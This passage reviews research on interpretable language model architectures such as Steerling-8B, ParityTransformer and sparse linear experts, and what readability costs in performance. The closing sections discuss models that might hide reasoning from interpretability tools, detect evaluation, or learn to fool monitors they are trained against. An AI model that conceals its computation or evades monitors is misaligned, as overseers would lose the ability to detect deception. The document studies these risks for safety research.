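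The penalty for using concepts appears to shrink with scale in these results, probably because every model had the same concept library, as Madsen and colleagues explain. The library made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model. This made the small models unusually bad for their size, so the improvement with scale looks steeper. Taken literally, the trend means that models with concepts eventually overtake ordinary ones, but the same effect could hide a small penalty that grows with scale.

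The experiment also covered a limited range. Among the models with concepts, the largest computing budget was about 31 times the smallest, and Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times as much computation as the largest of them. The team's preferred curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. This is fairly accurate for such a large extrapolation, but it shows only that models with concepts scale predictably. To measure how much concepts reduce performance at 8 billion parameters, the team would have needed an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data, but it compared Steerling-8B with other groups' models instead.

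| Model | Base version, average of 7 tests | Instruction-tuned version, average of 6 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not listed |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues say the base model scores within about 10% of these peers on average, although the peers used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The base scores support this, with Steerling-8B 11% below the six peers' average of 57.8. But the instruction-tuned version, which is trained to follow requests, scores about 26% below its peers' average.

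It is hard to say how much of either gap comes from the concept module. Steerling-8B had less training, and the team found problems in its first training run that had little to do with concepts. The training data included too little mathematics and code. For much of the run, more than half of the input was blanked out, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. A second, shorter round of training reversed that drop.

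The module's size is a smaller concern. It accounts for 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B and would fall below 1% in a frontier model with the same concept library, because the module grows in proportion to the network's width, while the transformer grows roughly with the square of it. But Guide Labs hopes to expand to millions of concepts, which would raise the share again.

The "fixed tax" also applies to a weaker bottleneck than the one in the 2025 post. Ismail and colleagues' formula in that post had no leftover, so every prediction had to go through the concepts. In a later test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the leftover reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, from about 36% to 31%. Random guessing scores 25%. Madsen and colleagues kept the leftover because of this loss, and noted that they did not know how the loss would change at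 larger scale.

### What the named concepts explain

By the team's measure, concepts account for 87.6% of the base model's predictions and 89.3% of the instruction-tuned model's. The rest comes from the leftover. The measure is

(|k·w| + |u·w|) / (|k·w| + |u·w| + |ε·w|),

so it counts named and unnamed concepts together. If the named concepts add 2 to a word's score, the unnamed ones 6 and the leftover 1, the result is 8/9, or 89%. It would be the same if the named concepts added nothing and the unnamed ones added 8. The published percentages therefore don't reveal how much of a prediction the named concepts explain.

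The named and unnamed concepts also overlap. The team's measure of this overlap rose from 1.55 in the base model to 2.86 after instruction tuning. Switching off the named medical concepts would leave in place any medical information held in the unnamed ones.

Guide Labs tested the names in two ways. In the first, people saw only the words most characteristic of a concept in the labelled text. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and judged 17% incoherent. In the second, a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, the library's names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit and names written by people scored 3.50. So the names often describe groups of passages well, but the testing did not involve Steerling-8B.

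In the second test, the team took a sample of concepts and listed the words that each concept's vector makes most likely. A language model then rated how well those words matched the concept's name. The base model averaged 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means that many of the words are off-topic and 4 means that there is only minor noise. The same language model had also written the concept names, so a human check would have been stronger evidence.

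A concept can also encode information that its name doesn't suggest. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that encodes gender as well. Its contribution to each word would be numerically correct, but the explanation would be incomplete. Good predictions alone don't keep a concept's meaning matched to its name. During most of the main training run, the team replaced the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels at least half the time. When they phased this out in a small model, its average rating for how well concepts matched their names fell from about 3.7 to 2.6, while its performance on language tasks stayed the same.

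The team also tried to steer the model by adding a concept's vector to its internal activity. After the first round of training, about a third of the sampled concepts never became active at any steering strength the team tried. After the team trained the model specifically to respond to steering, the average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and the score for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. When the concept was named in the prompt instead, the earlier version had scored 0.91 for expression and 1.59 for quality. The steering results show that the vectors can influence the text, but they are weaker evidence that the model normally relies on those concepts, because the team trained it to respond to steering.

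A forum user made a related objection in *Steerling-8B*, a post about the release. The user wrote that training a model's concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The objection overstates the problem at the final step, where each concept's contribution is part of the word's score. It works better against the claim that the concepts are the reasons for the model's output, because the 32 layers before the module may already have determined that output. The library also consists mostly of topics. Of its 33,732 labels, 38% fall under science, and only 8 belong to the category Guide Labs calls "alignment-relevant".

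## Whether such models can compete with standard transformers

Guide Labs had no matching ordinary model to compare with Steerling-8B. To isolate the disadvantage of a readable design, researchers have to train an ordinary transformer alongside the new one and match the two in some respect. Studies match them in different respects, which affects how large the disadvantage looks.

### Measuring the cost

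One option is to give both models the same text and the same amount of computation, then compare their loss. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. At a loss of 2.42, p is typically about 9%, and at 2.62 it is about 7%. Some researchers instead report perplexity, e raised to the power of the loss, which makes gaps look larger. A loss of 2.62 is 8% higher than a loss of 2.42, but the corresponding perplexity is 22% higher (13.7 versus 11.2).

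Benchmark scores are closer to what users care about, but small models often score too close to guessing for the differences to mean much.

For a developer, the most useful figure is the extra computation that the readable model needs to catch up, because it translates into money. A percentage of loss hides this figure, since loss falls very slowly as computation grows. As an illustration, suppose that

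loss = a · C^(−0.05),

where C is the amount of training computation. A model whose loss is higher by a fraction r then needs (1 + r)^(1/0.05), or (1 + r)^20, times as much computation to close the gap:

- A loss 2.5% higher takes 1.025^20, or about 1.6 times the computation.
- A loss 8% higher takes 1.08^20, or about 4.7 times.

The exponent is a round number close to those that Madsen and colleagues measured for models without concepts. With an exponent of −0.07, the multiples would fall to 1.4 and 3.0. The multiples would rise for models near the frontier, because text is partly unpredictable, which sets a floor on the loss, and the loss curve flattens as it approaches that floor.

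### Results from 2026

In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) compared models trained on the same data. In a standard transformer, the attention and feedforward steps add their results to the same vector, so it is hard to tell what each contributed. Kerce and Fox split the vector into two parts that add up to the whole, one written to only by attention and the other only by the feedforward step.

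They also restricted how attention heads exchange information. In the strictest version, each head works on its own slice of the vector and the slices never mix. In the version they recommend, one number per pair of heads controls how much information passes between them. With six heads, this gives a table of 36 numbers, compared with a matrix of about 266,000 in an ordinary model, so a researcher can read off which heads pass information to which.

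In models of about 29 million parameters, the loss rose from 2.42 with free mixing to 2.48 with the table, an increase of 2.5%. Fully separating the heads in both the attention and feedforward steps raised the loss to 2.62, about 8% higher than with free mixing. Separating them in the attention step alone raised it by 3.3%, so most of the 8% increase came from the feedforward step.

These figures leave out part of the performance penalty, because the baseline already had the split vector. In another experiment, the split alone made performance about 3% worse. If the two penalties multiply, the recommended version is about 6% worse than an ordinary transformer, which in the illustration means about three times the computation instead of 1.6 times. The measurements are also rough. For nearly the same configuration, Kerce and Fox list a loss of 2.48 in one experiment and 2.84 in another, a difference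 much larger than the penalties they were measuring.

There is some evidence that the separate heads are easier to understand. In one test, the best head identified the word that a pronoun referred to 48% of the time, compared with 25–30% for heads in the baseline. Kerce and Fox also forced each head to attend almost entirely to one token. The models still worked, and they took this as a sign that the models had learned discrete algorithms. But the baseline also still worked, with its loss rising by 20%, compared with 16% for the recommended version and 27% with separate attention heads.

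The ParityTransformer, introduced in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, is a stricter design tested at a larger scale. Before each feedforward step, the model has to rewrite its vector as a weighted sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. Codebooks work in a similar way, but a large learned dictionary fills the chip's memory and is slow to load. The ParityTransformer avoids this by computing each feature's direction from the feature's number instead of storing a dictionary.

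Every entry in a direction is +1/√d or −1/√d, where d is the number of entries. The sign is positive if a chosen set of binary digits in the feature's number contains an even number of ones, and negative if it contains an odd number. Feature 5, for example, is 101 in binary, so an entry based on the first and last digits is positive, while an entry based on only the first digit is negative. With well-chosen digits, a model with d = 2,048 can have about four million directions, all nearly perpendicular. The directions start out meaningless, but the team hypothesizes that training will give them readable meanings because the model can use only a few at a time.

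The team trained ordinary models of the same sizes until they reached almost the same loss, then compared the costs.

| Parameters | Training tokens, ordinary model | Training tokens, ParityTransformer | Time per token | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 million | 2.13 billion | 20 billion | 1.47 times | about 14 times |
| 1.3 billion | 3.0 billion | 20 billion | 1.22 times | about 8 times |

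The team calls this a "modest interpretability tax". The multiple is far below the 100 to 1,000 times reported for weight-sparse transformers, but it would raise the cost of a $10 million training run to $80–140 million. The multiple was lower for the larger model, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The true gap is probably wider, because the ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on only about 2 tokens per parameter, while the usual rule for making the best use of compute is about 20. A smaller ordinary model trained for longer would probably have reached the same loss with less compute.

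To measure readability, the team compared the ParityTransformer's features with those of sparse autoencoders trained on the ordinary models. In three well-studied tasks, such as choosing between "he" and "she", researchers could change the model's answer by editing fewer of the ParityTransformer's features than autoencoder features. But the ParityTransformer scored lower on a test of how well automatically written descriptions fit the features. It scored 0.80, while two kinds of autoencoder scored 0.86 and 0.89. The constraint also applies only to the feedforward steps. Attention still uses the ordinary vector, because an early version that also constrained attention was harder to interpret.

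Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, reported a design with no cost at all in equal-computation tests. It replaces each feedforward layer with a huge pool of single neurons, of which a small gating network selects a few for each token. The output is

Σ gᵢ · wᵢ · (vᵢ · z),

where z is the input, vᵢ and wᵢ are the selected neurons' input and output vectors, and gᵢ are the gating weights. The neurons have no nonlinear function, so once the gating weights are known, the whole layer is a single matrix that standard algebra can analyse. This simplification also improved performance. At the largest computing budget, perplexity was 18.2 without a nonlinear function and 20.6 with the best of the three that Schug tried.

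Models with these layers, with up to 4 billion parameters, had lower perplexity than ordinary transformers trained with the same amount of computation. Mixture-of-experts models also beat ordinary transformers, so much of the gain comes from having many parameters and using only a small share of them at a time, which developers can do without a readable design. Schug's training runs were also small; training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 50,000 times as much computation as the largest of them.

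The evidence that the design is competitive and the evidence that it is readable come from models of very different sizes. The interpretability study used a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Schug recorded which neurons the model selected for each word and looked for other words with similar selections. The closest matches for "dog" included other animals, and names matched other names, but the matches for "wore" had no apparent connection. Swapping the selections between sentence openings about different animals, such as "The turtle was," had only a moderate effect on the predicted next word.

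*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) reports good scaling for a design that replaces attention with learned vectors called prototypes. These gather information from the earlier text, and some come to represent nameable concepts such as "woman". The model also did well on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

### Whether developers would adopt a weaker model

Commercial developers compete on capability, so a readable model that performs worse is hard to sell. Schug wrote that earlier interpretable designs usually lost performance or scalability and "thus struggle to be adopted". *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a January 2026 survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, states that such models "typically underperform black-box architectures on large-scale, complex tasks". Most results so far fit that claim, but the survey's only citation for it is from 2024, before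 nearly all the large experiments.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* explained why a trade-off between readability and performance is likely. Deep learning works well because training is free to find whatever internal concepts suit the data, and nothing makes those concepts match human ones. A light push towards readability leaves the model almost as messy as before, while a hard push removes the freedom that made it capable. The commenter added that if researchers discovered structure the model needed anyway, building it in could improve both.

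Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people often assume this trade-off without demonstrating it. Her argument mainly concerned high-stakes decisions based on structured data, such as a defendant's age and number of previous offences. With a few meaningful inputs like these, a simple model can often match a complex one. Language models have to find their own features in raw text, so her examples are weak evidence about whether a readable language model could perform as well as a standard one. Her demand for evidence still applies, and Schug's result shows that a constraint meant to help interpretability doesn't always hurt performance.

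The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* is more optimistic than Zhang and colleagues, and concludes that transparency and scale "need not be mutually exclusive". The works it cites only partly support this conclusion. Mixture-of-experts models scale well but are not necessarily readable, and Tamkin and colleagues' codebooks were easier to read but reduced accuracy.

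Gao and colleagues wrote that the cost of weight-sparse transformers makes it unlikely that OpenAI will ever use the method "to directly pretrain frontier models", which is the closest thing to a statement from a frontier developer. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* sounds more hopeful and suggests that larger sparse models can be both capable and interpretable. The two statements are compatible, because larger sparse models offer a better trade-off between capability and interpretability than smaller ones but can still be far more expensive than ordinary models of the same ability.

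### Hardware and training methods

A design that needs no more computation than a standard transformer may still take longer to train because, as Schug acknowledged, current chips are optimised for dense calculations. Developers have also spent years tuning their training methods for standard transformers, and a readable design may depart from those methods in several ways at once. Madsen and colleagues, for example, chose diffusion for Steerling-8B partly because it trains the model on text with blanked-out tokens, which gives researchers a baseline for measuring how much each input word affects the output. But diffusion also gives up the usual left-to-right generation.

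Better engineering can remove some of this overhead. In the ParityTransformer experiments, a conventional learned dictionary made each token take 3 to 16 times as long to process as in an ordinary model. Computing the directions on the chip reduced this to between 1.2 and 2.1 times. In the forum discussion, one of the researchers behind weight-sparse transformers called the 100-to-1,000-fold figure "quite pessimistic" because the team had hardly tried to make its code efficient, but still doubted that the method would match frontier training.

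Faster code would only partly close the ParityTransformer's efficiency gap. Most of the remaining gap comes from needing 7 to 9 times as many training tokens, which suggests that the constraint itself slows learning.

### Small models as proxies

Readable designs may also lose their advantages as they grow. Kerce and Fox warned that the disadvantages of their design could increase in larger models if processing varied text depends more on computation spread across many parts of the network. They trained their models on curated school materials, which probably made readable structure easier to learn. Schug described extending the interpretability work to larger models as an important next step.

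A small readable model could be useful even if it can't compete with standard transformers, as the kind of proxy that Coefficient Giving was willing to fund. In the forum discussion, the researcher working on weight-sparse models argued that a model 100 times behind the frontier would be "super valuable" for understanding intelligence, and compared it to aliens giving us an interpretable GPT-3 without explaining how to build one.

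Another participant hoped that such a model would reveal how to build stronger and more controllable systems. The researcher doubted this, because saving computation requires different knowledge from understanding how a model generalises. The researcher also thought ordinary capabilities research would save far more computation for the same effort.

The proxy argument depends on the small readable model and the frontier model working in similar ways. If they solve a problem differently, even a perfect explanation of the small model could be misleading about the frontier model. Researchers can test the similarity by using the readable model to predict an unexpected failure in the opaque one, as Gao and colleagues did when they predicted errors on long nested lists. But the models in that test had similar abilities, and safety research would need such predictions to hold when one model is much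 more capable than the other. The small model may also lack the abilities of most concern, such as planning a deception over many steps.

### Readable parts and dangerous reasoning

A competitive and partly readable model could still hide the reasoning that matters for safety. Elhage and colleagues warned against judging their softmax linear units by the readable neurons alone. The essayist Gwern Branwen, quoted in *Interpretability isn't Free*, called an "interpretable" model the only thing more dangerous than an uninterpretable one. Gwern worried that penalizing unreadable computation might reward covert computation, and compared this to CycleGAN, an image-translation network that learned to hide information about the original picture inside the translated one.

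None of the 2026 experiments shows a language model doing this, but they don't rule it out. In the ParityTransformer, information can travel through attention without passing through the readable features, and Steerling-8B has unnamed concepts and a leftover component. Kerce and Fox wrote that their architecture doesn't automatically make a model's behaviour transparent. It may show which words influenced a prediction without showing why the model chose them.

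The method used to find an explanation can also create false confidence in it. Pruning, for example, found misleading circuits in weight-sparse models. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* cites earlier work in which similar pruning methods made networks with random weights perform well on image tasks.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability can't justify very high confidence that a model is not deceptive. He recommended using it as one safeguard among several, partly because behavioural tests are also flawed, since models can already detect when someone is evaluating them. Nanda was writing about interpretability in general, and a design that forced all of a model's reasoning through readable parts would weaken his argument, but no language model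 so far has such a design.

### Cheaper tools for ordinary models

Readable architectures also have to compete with post-hoc methods, which developers can apply to the models they already have. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda described himself as "a big convert to probes". A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect one property, such as whether a request is harmful. It needs no new architecture and little computation.

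In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained why his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models in near-complete detail. In one case he described, the ambitious methods were useless, but subtracting the model's activity on one prompt from its activity on another worked. If a developer only needs to detect or change one behaviour, it is hard to justify using eight times the resources for a readable model. The case for a new architecture is stronger when researchers don't know in advance which behaviour to look for, because a probe finds only what someone has trained it to find.

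Interpretability can also guide the training of an ordinary model. The essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that the best interpretability methods tend to be ones that can directly improve models. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes a way to do this called "intentional design". For example, a model trained on mathematics problems answered in pirate slang learns both the mathematics and the slang. Goodfire wants to split each training update into named features so that the developer can keep the mathematics and discard the slang.

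The proposal doesn't require a new architecture and lets developers keep training at scale. Goodfire presents this as consistent with the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that general methods that use more computation tend to perform better in the long run. But the proposal relies on post-hoc tools to identify the features correctly, so it loses the main advantage of building readability into the network.

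Training on interpretability signals also carries a risk that a fixed architectural constraint may avoid. A model rewarded for looking good to a monitor may learn to fool it. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls such training "the Most Forbidden Technique". A commenter in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* similarly objected to Goodfire's plan, arguing that training pressure would move into whatever parts of the model researchers don't understand.

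Goodfire acknowledges that simple versions fail. If a developer blocks the direction for pirate slang, the model finds another way to represent it. In work on reducing false statements, the company instead ran its probe on a copy of the model that training could not alter. It reported that the probe still detected false statements in the trained model after up to billions of training tokens. Goodfire also suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. It concedes that this may offer limited protection because the most successful tools rely on some of the same assumptions about how models represent information, so a model that learned to evade one might evade the others.
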